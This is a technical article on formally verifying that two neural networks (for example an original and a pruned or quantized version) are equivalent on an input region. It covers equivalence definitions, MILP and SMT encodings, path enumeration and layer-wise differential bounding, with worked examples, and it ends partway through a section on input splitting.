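# Proving that two neural networks are equivalent: formal verification and its computational hardness

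## What it means for two networks to agree on an input region

Equivalence verification means proving mathematically that two neural networks behave alike on every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software instead of sampling their behaviour. "Alike" may mean that the networks' numerical outputs stay within a fixed distance of each other, or that both networks choose the same label. The set of inputs may be anything from small variations of one photograph to the full range of values a set of sensors can produce.

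Engineers need to compare two networks when they change one that already works. They may prune it (delete weights or whole neurons that contribute little), quantize it (store the weights with fewer digits) or retrain it on further data. The new network needs fewer resources to run or is more up to date, but before it goes into service, somebody has to know whether it still behaves like the old one. We call the original the reference network and the changed one the second network.

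Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, work with networks that might one day sort particle collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The first stage of filtering there runs on custom hardware under a strict time limit, so the network must be very small, and pruning is a natural way to shrink it. They also test networks that advise pilots on avoiding mid-air collisions. Earlier researchers had pruned 5 to 30 percent of the neurons from these networks.

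The usual evidence that a change such as compression did no harm to a network is accuracy on a test set. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that most compression techniques rely on such evidence, without formal proof. But two networks with the same accuracy can get different items right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that compressed language models whose accuracy was within 2 percent of the original's often changed 5 percent or more of their answers, and 13.6 percent in the worst case. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gathered 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two accuracies were identical in 145 of them, yet in 128 of those the models got different items right. Across the 145, the median share of items affected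 was 7.2 percent. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

Only the average matters for some uses, but not for all. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of reusing stored outputs and running regression tests between model versions, which both need the second model to make the same decisions as the first, right or wrong. An aircraft controller is similar, since its designers may have spent years validating the reference network and would like that work to apply to its replacement.

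### Layers, weights and linear pieces

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of constants b (the bias), and applies a fixed function f to each entry of the result. Bollig (2026) writes this as f(Ax + b) in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. Each entry of the layer's output is the output of one neuron. In a ReLU network, the hidden layers use f(z) = ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. Its outputs are either quantities the network estimates (regression) or scores for a list of labels, where the label with the highest score is the network's answer (classification).

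A small example from Bollig's notes has three hidden neurons and computes the larger of two numbers:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = max(x₁, x₂).

The last two terms on the left add up to x₂, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Swapping x₁ and x₂ changes the weights but not the function, so comparing weights doesn't test whether two networks are equivalent. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) study how to copy a network by querying it, and list general ways to change weights without changing behaviour. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, add a neuron that never contributes, or multiply everything that enters a neuron by some positive c and divide what leaves it by c.

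ReLU networks are open to proof because each hidden neuron either passes its input along (on) or outputs zero (off). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern of on and off form a polyhedron, a flat-sided region. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) defines a piecewise linear network as one whose input space is a union of polyhedra, with the network linear on each. The definition also covers convolutional layers and max-pooling, but not smooth functions such as the sigmoid. The number of pieces is finite but can be enormous. One of the digit-recognition networks in Teuber and colleagues' experiments has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, so it has up to 2²⁰⁰ patterns, although many of them may correspond to no input.

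### Why testing does not settle the matter

Suppose the reference network takes one number between 0 and 1. Build the second network by adding three neurons to it, which contribute

ReLU(k(x − a)) − 2ReLU(k(x − a − w)) + ReLU(k(x − a − 2w)),

with w = 5 × 10⁻⁷, k = 2 × 10⁶, and a some point inside the interval. Up to x = a all three terms are zero. Then the first one switches on and the sum climbs with slope k, reaching kw = 1 at x = a + w. There the second term switches on with twice the slope and the opposite sign, so the sum falls back and arrives at zero at x = a + 2w. From that point the third term is on as well, the slopes cancel, and the sum stays at zero. The two networks are identical except on an interval one millionth wide, in the middle of which they differ by 1.

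A tester who tries 100,000 inputs, drawn uniformly at random, misses that interval with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The tester needs around three million draws for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. If the networks agree on all 100,000 inputs, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on less than 0.003 percent of the input region. That conclusion is true here, but it only limits how common disagreement is and doesn't show that the networks agree everywhere.

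If a network has only one input, brute force could check every value. There are only about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) used a billion samples per network because running them took under an hour. Brute force quickly becomes infeasible with more inputs. Jagielski and colleagues use the same three-neuron shape for each of k inputs and combine the k spikes through one more ReLU, so that the output is nonzero only in the box where all the spikes overlap. If each input can take p values, this box can be as small as a p⁻ᵏ fraction of the input space. A query that misses the box rules out only one possible position for it, so in the worst case someone who sees only inputs and outputs needs about pᵏ queries. For ten pixels with 256 levels each, that is more than 10²⁴.

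The construction is a worst case, and no pruning procedure adds spikes on purpose. Still, trained networks are known for small pockets of odd behaviour. An adversarial example, for instance, is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) point out in *ReluDiff* that testing may find such inputs quickly but cannot show that there are none.

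Even with more careful statistics, testing on samples supports only a statistical claim about agreement. *Cryptanalytic Extraction* distinguishes agreement within epsilon on all but a 10⁻⁹ fraction of inputs, which it estimates from a billion samples, from agreement within epsilon everywhere, which it calls infeasible to compute directly. For benchmarks, Singh proposes a paired test with a margin fixed in advance. None of the 16 published equivalence claims in Singh's audit had declared a margin. In one experiment, two quantized versions of a 7-billion-parameter model differed in correctness on 17.66 percent of 1,000 arithmetic problems. Certifying that their accuracies were within 2 percentage points of each other would have taken 2,730 problems. The test improves on a bare accuracy figure, but it certifies only that the two averages are close for questions like those in the benchmark. Two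 models that disagree on a third of all questions can pass if the disagreements balance out and the test has enough questions.

### Two definitions of agreement

Here f₁ is the reference network, f₂ is the second network, and X is the set of inputs on which they should agree. Agreement on X has two main definitions in the literature.

The networks are epsilon-equivalent on X if, for every x in X,

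‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε.

The bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Under the maximum norm, a common choice, the condition is that each output differs by less than ε between the two networks.

They are top-label equivalent on X (the papers write "Top-1 equivalent") if, for every x in X,

argmaxᵢ f₁,ᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ f₂,ᵢ(x),

where f₁,ᵢ(x) is the score the reference network gives to label i, and argmax picks out the label with the highest score. Teuber and colleagues, in the 2021 paper, recommend the first definition for regression, where the numbers themselves matter, and the second for classification.

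Neither definition of equivalence, having scores within ε of each other or assigning the same label, implies the other. Suppose the reference network outputs the scores (0.50, 0.49) on some input and the second network outputs (0.49, 0.50). Each score differs by only 0.01, so the pair passes any epsilon test with ε above 0.01, but the labels differ. If the outputs are instead (10, 0) and (1, 0), the labels match, but the first scores differ by 9, so the pair fails any epsilon test with ε below 9. In their 2024 experiments, Teuber and colleagues found cases where the two definitions gave different results for the same networks and inputs.

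Epsilon-equivalence guarantees that two networks choose the same label wherever the reference network's lead is large enough, though the converse does not hold. Suppose the networks are epsilon-equivalent in the maximum norm, and on some input the reference network scores its best label k at least 2ε above every other label j. The second network's score for k is then more than f₁,ₖ − ε, and its score for j is less than f₁,ⱼ + ε. Since f₁,ₖ − ε is at least f₁,ⱼ + ε, both networks choose k. They can choose different labels only where the reference network's lead is less than 2ε. This is one motive for a third definition, confidence-threshold equivalence, which requires the same label only where the reference network is confident.

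Definitions of agreement can give different results when labels tie. Suppose the reference network outputs (1, 0) and the second outputs (1, 1). Bollig's formula compares the sets of top labels, {1} and {1, 2}, so the networks disagree. Teuber and colleagues state their condition as an implication: if a label is at the top in the reference network, it must be at the top, possibly jointly, in the second. On that reading the networks agree, but they would disagree if the second were the reference. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a proof covers every input in X, including those where two labels tie.

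Both definitions can be stated formally, unlike most properties of neural networks. Bollig remarks that it would be extremely hard to state formally when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who had such a statement would probably not need the network. An equivalence property avoids this difficulty by using the reference network as the standard, but the second network then inherits the reference network's mistakes.

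### The choice of region

Every equivalence claim is relative to an input region X. Epsilon-equivalence needs a region because two networks' outputs can differ by arbitrarily large amounts over all real inputs. For example, rounding the weight in f₁(x) = 2.1x gives f₂(x) = 2x, and the outputs differ by 0.1|x|. This difference is below 0.5 for |x| < 5, but no ε bounds it over all real numbers. Researchers therefore fix a bounded region, normally a box (each input has a lower and an upper limit) or a polytope (a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities).

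Much of the work on images uses small regions around known data points, so each proof covers one image and its near copies. One family of tests, which Teuber and colleagues took from earlier work, uses 100 reference images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, each with 784 pixels. Either every pixel may differ from its value in the reference image by a few units, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels may take any value while the others stay fixed.

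In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found that the regions around MNIST training images where a single network's label can be proved constant contained none of the test images. In their illustration, a misclassified image lies at distance 0.2 from a training image, measured by the largest change to any one pixel. A region with a constant label must stop short of that distance, but a real test image is much further from its nearest training image. Equivalence is a different property, and two networks may disagree elsewhere, but a proof that they agree on regions of this size would still leave out the images people later give them.

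At the other extreme, the region is a box containing every possible input, most of which are noise that no camera will ever produce. Jagielski and colleagues note that natural inputs tend to occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space. A disagreement in the box is a true counterexample to the equivalence claim, but it may be of no practical interest. One is also nearly certain to exist. Teuber and colleagues write that top-label equivalence on large parts of the input space is typically impossible to prove because pruning changes what a network does.

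Some choices of region are compromises. For the particle-collision networks, Teuber and colleagues use boxes that reach from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations from the mean of each input. Geng and colleagues define regions by the network's own neurons. They record which neurons are consistently on or consistently off for nearly all training images of a given digit, and the region is every input that produces the same pattern. The regions they could verify contained up to 84 percent of the test images. A proof on any region X gives no information about inputs outside X, so somebody has to argue by other means that X contains the inputs that matter.

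### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verification tool takes the two networks, the region X and the required kind of agreement. It may prove that the networks agree in this way throughout X, find a counterexample, or stop without a result, in which case the verdict is "unknown". A counterexample is an input in X on which the agreement fails, and anyone can check it by running both networks on that input.

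A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it settles every instance. Random testing can only refute equivalence, not prove it. A complete method may still return "unknown" in practice because it ran out of time. Some of these timeouts are unavoidable because deciding either kind of equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete. This means roughly that a "no" answer has a short, checkable proof, while a "yes" answer is not expected to have one in general.

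The other source of "unknown" is over-approximation. To follow a whole region through a network exactly, a tool may have to treat a huge number of linear pieces one by one. It takes far less computation to find a simple set that contains every value the network can produce, and possibly some that it cannot. The first neuron in an example from Paulsen and colleagues shows how this loses precision. It computes max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), and rounding its weights to whole numbers gives max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂). Suppose x₁ ranges over [4, 6] and x₂ over [1, 5], and the claim is that the two values always differ by less than 2. The claim is true because the difference before the ReLU is 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂, which is at most 1.1, and a ReLU never widens a gap. But a tool that bounds each neuron separately gets [0, 9.3] for the first value and [0, 10] for the second, and those intervals allow a difference as large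 as 10. The pair 0 and 10 is spurious, because no single input produces both.

If the bounds satisfy the claim despite their slack, they prove it, because they contain all the real values. If they don't, the claim could still be true or false. The tool can then test concrete inputs in search of a counterexample, or split the region into smaller ones and compute new bounds on each. Splitting works in this example. When the region is divided into 200 squares of side 0.2, the same crude method never puts the difference above 1.88, which proves the claim. Checking 200 squares takes little computation, but with 784 pixels, halving each side just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so a practical tool has to choose its splits carefully or start with tighter bounds.

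Cutting the input region into smaller boxes does not always give a complete method. Teuber and colleagues do not claim completeness for their 2024 tool because it only cuts parallel to the axes. The border between two linear pieces usually runs at an angle to the axes, so some box will straddle it however small the boxes become. Their tool still proved equivalence in more cases than the complete solvers they compared it with, which suggests that theoretical completeness is a poor guide to what a tool will resolve in two minutes, the time limit in most of their tests.

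The soundness theorems treat weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, both when it runs the network and when it calculates the verifier's bounds. According to the same paper, none of the equivalence verifiers available at the time had a principled argument that its guarantees hold despite this rounding.

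## Encoding both networks as constraints for a solver

Bounding each neuron separately produced the spurious pair 0 and 10 because it discards the fact that both networks receive the same input. An exact encoding preserves this fact by writing both networks as one list of equations and inequalities with shared input variables. We add the condition that the outputs disagree and give the problem to a general-purpose solver. Any solution is a counterexample to equivalence. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the networks agree throughout the region.

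### Two networks as one

A product network combines two networks on a shared input. It copies the input x into both halves, each half computes its own layers with no connections to the other, and a final layer subtracts one list of outputs from the other. Subtraction is linear, so the product of two ReLU networks is also a ReLU network. Under the maximum norm, the two networks are epsilon-equivalent exactly when each output of the product network stays strictly between −ε and ε. In principle, any tool that verifies single ReLU networks can check this.

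Teuber and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 paper that explicitly building the product network makes it larger than the two original networks combined. Two layers that each map 100 neurons to 100 neurons have 20,000 weights in total, but the stacked layer has a 200 × 200 matrix with 40,000 entries, half of them zero. If one network has fewer layers, it also needs extra layers that just pass values along. The encodings below avoid both problems by keeping the networks separate and linking them only through the input variables and the final comparison.

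### Turning a ReLU into inequalities

A mixed-integer linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated.

Take a neuron with input z and output y = max(0, z), and suppose we know that l ≤ z ≤ u on the input region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and we write y = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and we write y = 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and we add a variable s that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

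y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·s,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

With s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. With s = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. So s records the neuron's phase, on or off, and the inequalities allow only the correct value of y. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, calls this the big-M encoding, where M is a constant at least as large as any input the neuron can receive.

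The encoding is correct for any bounds l and u that contain every value z can take, but tight bounds make it much easier to solve. Solvers typically begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1, because a linear program without whole-number variables is quick to solve. The inequalities then allow any point (z, y) in the triangle between y = max(0, z) and the line y = u(z − l)/(u − l). Wider bounds make this triangle larger and the solver's first estimate looser. In a procedure called branch and bound, the solver then tries s = 0 and s = 1 separately for one neuron after another, and drops a branch once its estimate rules out a counterexample there.

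*Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) computes bounds by passing intervals through the layers, then tightens them by solving small mixed-integer programs, each covering two layers and limited to 20 seconds. Each neuron found to be stable removes the need for one integer variable.

### The condition on the outputs

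To check epsilon-equivalence under the maximum norm, we maximise f₁,ᵢ(x) − f₂,ᵢ(x) and f₂,ᵢ(x) − f₁,ᵢ(x) for each output i. The networks are epsilon-equivalent exactly when all these maxima are below ε. Kleine Büning and colleagues combined these maximisations into one program, with extra 0/1 variables to encode the absolute values and select the largest. They maximised the difference instead of searching for any violation because a solver might return a very small violation, whereas the maximum shows how far apart the networks can get.

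For top-label equivalence, we take each ordered pair of different labels k and j, require that f₁,ₖ(x) is at least as large as every other score of the reference network, and maximise f₂,ⱼ(x) − f₂,ₖ(x). A positive maximum gives an input for which the reference network outputs k but the second network scores j above k. With ten labels there are 90 pairs. Alternatively, a single program can use 0/1 variables to select k. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. We can leave it out because it never changes the order of the scores, and this avoids its exponentials, which do not fit into a linear program.

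To avoid counting a tie in the reference network as a disagreement, Kleine Büning and colleagues required that network's top score to lead by a small positive margin, because a linear program cannot express a strict inequality. Their search therefore misses any disagreement where the reference network's lead is smaller than this margin. Confidence-threshold equivalence can use the same constraints with a larger margin, which depends on the confidence delta.

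### A worked example

Let the reference network be f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and the second network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1.1), with the input region [0, 2]. Both rise with slope 1 and then level off, f at height 1 and g at height 1.1. The neuron ReLU(x) is always on in this region. The other two are unstable, since x − 1 ranges over [−1, 1] and x − 1.1 over [−1.1, 0.9]. Two unstable neurons have four phase combinations, but the one with x − 1 off and x − 1.1 on would need x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.1 at once. The other three are feasible:

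| Neuron x − 1 | Neuron x − 1.1 | Inputs | f(x) | g(x) | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | x | 0 |
| on | off | 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.1 | 1 | x | 0.1, at x = 1.1 |
| on | on | 1.1 ≤ x ≤ 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The largest gap is 0.1, so the networks are epsilon-equivalent on [0, 2] for every ε above 0.1.

Branch and bound can reach this result without visiting all the combinations. If both 0/1 variables can take fractional values, the inequalities allow a gap of 0.55. At x = 1.1, for instance, the neuron that receives x − 1 = 0.1 may output anything from 0.1 to 0.55. Branch and bound then fixes that neuron's phase. If it is off, then x ≤ 1, so the other neuron is off as well and the gap is zero. If it is on, then x ≥ 1, and x − 1.1 ranges only over [−0.1, 0.9]. With these tighter bounds, the relaxed inequalities limit the gap to 0.1, so the solver doesn't need to fix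 the second neuron's phase.

### Small digit classifiers

Later papers call Kleine Büning and colleagues' program MILPEquiv. The researchers compared a reference network with pruned versions of it and with smaller networks they had trained to imitate its outputs. The reference network classified 8 × 8 pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 16, and had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons. Most of the imitating networks had 36 hidden neurons, which made 84 for the pair.

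The researchers looked for the largest region on which the labels agree, rather than fixing one in advance. They took five clusters of similar training images and measured distance from the centre of each cluster by adding up the changes to all pixels. They then minimised the radius at which a disagreement exists. Maximising the radius directly doesn't work, because the solver can leave x at the centre, where the networks agree, and make the radius arbitrarily large. Pruning up to half of the weights made little difference to these radii, but at 80 and 90 percent they were much smaller. Among the imitators, the one with three layers of 12 neurons had smaller radii on some clusters than others with the same number of neurons in one or two layers.

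These runs took between one and 30 minutes, and the number of 0/1 variables seemed to affect the time most. Kleine Büning and colleagues also tried a weaker property, which requires only that the reference network's label be among the second network's top two. This property was harder to check, and after three hours the solver had found only upper and lower bounds on the radius.

One counterexample lay within a radius of 13.6. It looked like a zero to the researchers, and the reference network also classified it as a zero, but the version with 20 percent of its weights removed classified it as a six. Changing a single pixel from blank to full moves the input a distance of 16, so the regions in which these networks agree can be small. When the input was unrestricted, the solver found counterexamples within a minute.

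### Logical formulas instead of 0/1 variables

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula containing arithmetic true. This encoding doesn't need the bounds l and u, because it writes each ReLU as a choice between two cases: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z < 0 and y = 0. The formula combines these cases for both networks and adds the condition that their outputs disagree. If no values satisfy the formula, the networks are equivalent.

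Many of their experiments used MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey-scale images of digits, for which a network has 784 inputs and ten labels. The solver, Z3, proved that two copies of an MNIST classifier with 7,960 parameters were equal in about 2.5 seconds. For two copies of a network with 5.6 million parameters, it needed only about 25 minutes. The researchers also randomly changed parameters in one copy of the small network. With one parameter changed, Z3 still proved epsilon-equivalence in 30 seconds, for a large tolerance of ε = 10, but ran out of time on top-label equivalence. With two changed, no check finished within ten minutes. Z3 presumably benefits when both halves of the formula are identical, so the times for exact copies don't indicate how long it would take on networks that differ.

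Z3 was much better at finding disagreements than at proving equivalence. For four of five pairs of MNIST networks with different architectures, it found an image that the two networks classified differently in two minutes or less. On the fifth pair, it ran out of memory. Z3 failed to prove equivalence even for some networks with few inputs. Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared three versions of a lane-keeping controller, saved after 30, 35 and 40 rounds of training. The controller has six inputs and one output, a steering angle between −1.04 and 1.04. They checked whether the versions' outputs always stay within 0.5 of each other, about a quarter of the full range, but none of the three comparisons finished.

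### Following sets of inputs through both networks

Both encodings leave the choice of phases to a solver that has no special information about layers. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues instead extended path enumeration, which others had developed for single networks, to pairs of networks. Their tool, NNEquiv, sends a set of inputs through the network layer by layer and splits the set whenever a neuron could be either on or off.

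The tool represents each set as a star set, the set of all points c + Gα, where c is a centre, G is a matrix, and α is a vector of variables ranging over a polytope P. A layer's weighted sum Ax + b changes c to Ac + b and G to AG, but does not change P. At an unstable neuron, the tool splits the set in two by adding a linear constraint to P, so that the neuron is on in one part and off in the other.

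The variables α keep the same meaning through every layer, so the final constraints on a piece of the output also describe which inputs led to it. Once the reference network has produced a piece with constraints P₁, NNEquiv restricts the original input set to the α in P₁ and sends only that part through the second network, where further splits may shrink P₁ to P₂. On P₂, both outputs are linear functions of the same α, so their difference is (c₁ − c₂) + (G₁ − G₂)α. A linear program finds the largest difference for each output.

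In the worked example, the input is x = 1 + α with α in [−1, 1]. The network f splits this interval at α = 0. In the lower half, x − 1.1 is always negative, so g does not split it again, and both outputs equal 1 + α. In the upper half, g splits at α = 0.1. This gives the three pieces in the table, and the infeasible combination never arises.

Teuber and colleagues tested NNEquiv on digit classifiers and on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five inputs, which describe the courses and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder, and recommends no action, a gentle turn or a sharp turn. Four of the nine benchmarks paired an ACAS Xu network with a retrained version or a smaller network that imitates it. The other five used digit images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels.

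The version that split at every unstable neuron took 54,390 seconds (about 15 hours) on the nine benchmarks. Over-approximating the ReLUs, and splitting only where the resulting bounds failed to prove the claim, cut this to 2,489 seconds. Over-approximation adds variables to the description of each set. Replacing the combined effect of these variables with a constant kept the linear programs small and cut the total to 1,631 seconds.

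NNEquiv needed a rule for when to stop splitting and start over-approximating. Switching too early makes the proof fail and wastes the work, while switching too late leaves the tool with more pieces than necessary. The rule it used assumed that each branch would need one split fewer than the branch before it, and took 1,553 seconds in total, 35 times faster than the exact version. A more cautious rule, based on the largest number of splits that any earlier branch had needed, took 19,191 seconds. With the right number computed in advance for every branch, the total was 635 seconds, so a better rule could cut the 1,553 seconds by more than half.

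Whether NNEquiv or MILPEquiv was faster depended on the type of network. With ε = 0.05, MILPEquiv failed to finish three of the four ACAS Xu pairs within three hours, while NNEquiv solved each in under six minutes. MILPEquiv was faster on four of the five digit pairs, in one case taking 3.9 seconds when NNEquiv took 94.5. Teuber and colleagues suspected that the number of inputs explains the difference, because their linear-programming solver was about ten times slower with 64 inputs than with five. The sample was small, with nine pairs and one region per pair, and the researchers had chosen the regions to be hard for the exact version of their own tool.

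NNEquiv had a clearer advantage in finding counterexamples. The researchers built 900 regions, each around an input on which the two networks differed, and allowed two minutes for each. NNEquiv found a counterexample in 890 regions. MILPEquiv did so in 305, or 315 when they switched off its slow computation of bounds. Running both networks on each region's centre point would have refuted equivalence in all 900 cases, so the experiment compares how quickly the solvers find any violation but doesn't show that either can find disagreements that sampling would miss.

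### Quantized networks

The encodings so far treat a quantized network as an ordinary one with rounded weights. In a fully quantized network, however, each neuron also rounds its output and caps it at a maximum value. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a small example in which rounding only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044, and rounding the neurons' outputs as well raises this to 0.067. The QEBVerif tool first bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If those bounds don't prove the claim, it encodes both networks as a mixed-integer program and adds the bounds as extra constraints to help the solver.

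Zhang and colleagues applied this to ACAS Xu and to MNIST networks with up to 4,890 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, at 4 to 10 bits. For the largest network at 8 bits, the difference bounds alone proved 27 of 150 claims, while bounding the two networks separately proved none. Some of the 123 unproved claims may be false.

*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses equivalence checking to choose how to quantize a network. A search procedure proposes a number of bits for each layer. The tool then writes the original and quantized networks as a C program, and software that normally looks for bugs in C code checks whether their labels can differ. If it finds a counterexample, the next proposal has to get that input right. Every run that finished accepted the first proposal, so the experiments never tested this feedback step. All five ACAS Xu networks passed, with 5 to 14 bits per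 layer. Two small MNIST networks passed when at most ten pixels could vary, but the check timed out when all 784 could.

The proofs covered only a region around one sample input for each label. One iris flower classifier passed the check even though quantization lowered its accuracy on test data from 93.3 to 83.3 percent.

### The growth in phase combinations

If two networks have n unstable neurons between them, there are up to 2ⁿ phase combinations, and each is a separate linear program. For 84 neurons this is about 2 × 10²⁵, and a pair of ACAS Xu networks has 600 neurons. The solver never examines most of the combinations, since many are infeasible and it can discard others in large groups, as in the worked example. Teuber and colleagues note that the observed growth usually stays far below the worst case. But a larger region makes more neurons unstable, and with a smaller ε the solver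 can discard fewer groups early. On three of the four ACAS Xu pairs, MILPEquiv ran out of time when ε was 0.05 or less.

Nearly identical networks can be harder to compare by exact splitting than less similar ones. If the second network is the reference network with slightly rounded weights, each of its neurons switches on at slightly different inputs than the corresponding reference neuron. Each such pair can cut off a thin sliver of the input region, like the interval from 1 to 1.1 in the worked example, and the tool has to check every sliver. The slivers also cause numerical errors. One linear-programming solver gave Teuber and colleagues very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before, so they used an exact solver to confirm that a branch was empty before dropping it.

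For networks whose weights differ only by rounding, Teuber and colleagues recommended Paulsen and colleagues' approach of bounding the difference between corresponding neurons directly, which works best when the weights are close. They adopted it in their 2024 tool, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) builds on that work.

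## Bounding the difference between two networks layer by layer

If the reference network computes f₁(x) = 2.1x and the second network computes f₂(x) = 2x, with x in [−1, 1], their outputs range over [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2]. Subtracting one interval from the other gives a bound of [−4.1, 4.1] on the difference, although the true difference, 0.1x, stays within [−0.1, 0.1].

Paulsen and colleagues use this example to motivate differential verification. Their tool, ReluDiff, pairs every neuron in the reference network with its counterpart in the second network and bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer, instead of bounding each network separately and subtracting at the end.

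For linear functions, a simpler remedy is to keep each output as a formula in x, called a symbolic interval. Subtracting the formulas then gives the right answer, 2.1x − 2x = 0.1x. This stops working at the first unstable neuron. On [−1, 1], max(0, 2.1x) is not linear, so a tool of this kind replaces it with the interval [0, 2.1]. It also replaces max(0, 2x) with [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−2, 2.1], but the true range of the difference is [0, 0.1].

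### Comparing a network with itself

Paulsen and colleagues tested the extreme case of two identical networks. They joined the two copies into one product network and gave it to ReluVal and DeepPoly, two leading verifiers for single networks at the time. ReluVal, which bounds neurons with symbolic intervals and splits the input region when the bounds are too loose, was still running after several hours. DeepPoly computes tighter bounds but does not split, so more time would not have helped. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the copies agree to within any tolerance, however small.

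The SMT solver Z3 also handled exact copies, but it could not finish once two parameters of a small digit classifier had changed. Differential verification degrades more gradually because of how a difference passes through a layer.

### Through the weights

Let x be the list of numbers that some layer of the reference network receives, and y the list that the same layer of the second network receives. The two layers compute W₁x + b₁ and W₂y + b₂. If we subtract one from the other, and then add and subtract W₁y, we get

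(W₁x + b₁) − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁(x − y) + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The term W₁(x − y) is the difference from earlier layers, multiplied by this layer's weights W₁. The other two terms are the difference this layer adds because its weights and biases differ between the networks. The equation is exact, and it is useful because x − y and W₁ − W₂ are both small when the networks are similar, even if x and y vary a lot.

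Both networks receive the same input, so their difference is zero before the first layer. If their weights and biases are also the same, every term on the right is zero in every layer, for any input region. This is why one pass was enough for the identical copies.

The rounding example from the first section, with x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], shows how the rule applies when weights do change. Rounding adds 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ to the first hidden neuron's input, an increase of between 0.5 and 1.1. It changes the input of the other neuron in that layer from 1.1x₁ + x₂ to x₁ + x₂, a decrease of between 0.4 and 0.6.

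### Through the ReLUs

Now let x and y be single numbers, the inputs to a pair of corresponding ReLU neurons. Each neuron may be on throughout the region, off throughout it, or unstable, which makes nine combinations:

| Reference neuron | Second network's neuron | Difference after the ReLUs | Linear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | yes |
| on | on | x − y | yes |
| on | off | x | yes |
| off | on | −y | yes |
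| unstable | off | max(0, x) | no |
| off | unstable | −max(0, y) | no |
| unstable | on | max(x − y, −y) | no |
| on | unstable | min(x − y, x) | no |
| unstable | unstable | between 0 and x − y | no |

When both neurons are stable, the difference after the ReLUs is a linear function of x and y, so a tool can propagate it without adding error. The other five cases need an over-approximation.

The last row matters most for similar networks, because two neurons with nearly equal weights tend to be unstable together. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers and never widens the gap between them. So if x − y lies in an interval that contains zero, the difference after the ReLUs lies in the same interval. For max(0, 2.1x) and max(0, 2x), this bounds the difference to [−0.1, 0.1], compared with [−2, 2.1] from separate bounds.

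If x − y always has the same sign, the end of the interval nearer zero moves to zero. In the rounding example, the first hidden neuron is unstable in both networks, and rounding raises its input by between 0.5 and 1.1, so its output rises by between 0 and 1.1. The other neuron is always on, so its output falls by exactly as much as its input.

The example network has a further hidden layer and one output. Paulsen and colleagues computed bounds on the output difference in three ways, none of which split the input region:

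| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network's output, then subtract | [−25.76, 22.93] |
| Keep formulas in x₁ and x₂ through a product network | [−21.36, 19.13] |
| Bound the difference in every layer (ReluDiff) | [−0.53, 6.81] |

Formulas alone help only a little here, because the tool has to give up some of them at the first unstable neuron. ReluDiff also has to bound the neurons of both networks individually, to determine which are unstable and how large y can be. But the looseness in those bounds affects the bound on the difference mainly through the small factor W₁ − W₂.

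### Choosing where to split

If the bounds at the output are not tight enough and a fixed number of sample inputs reveal no counterexample, ReluDiff halves the region along one input.

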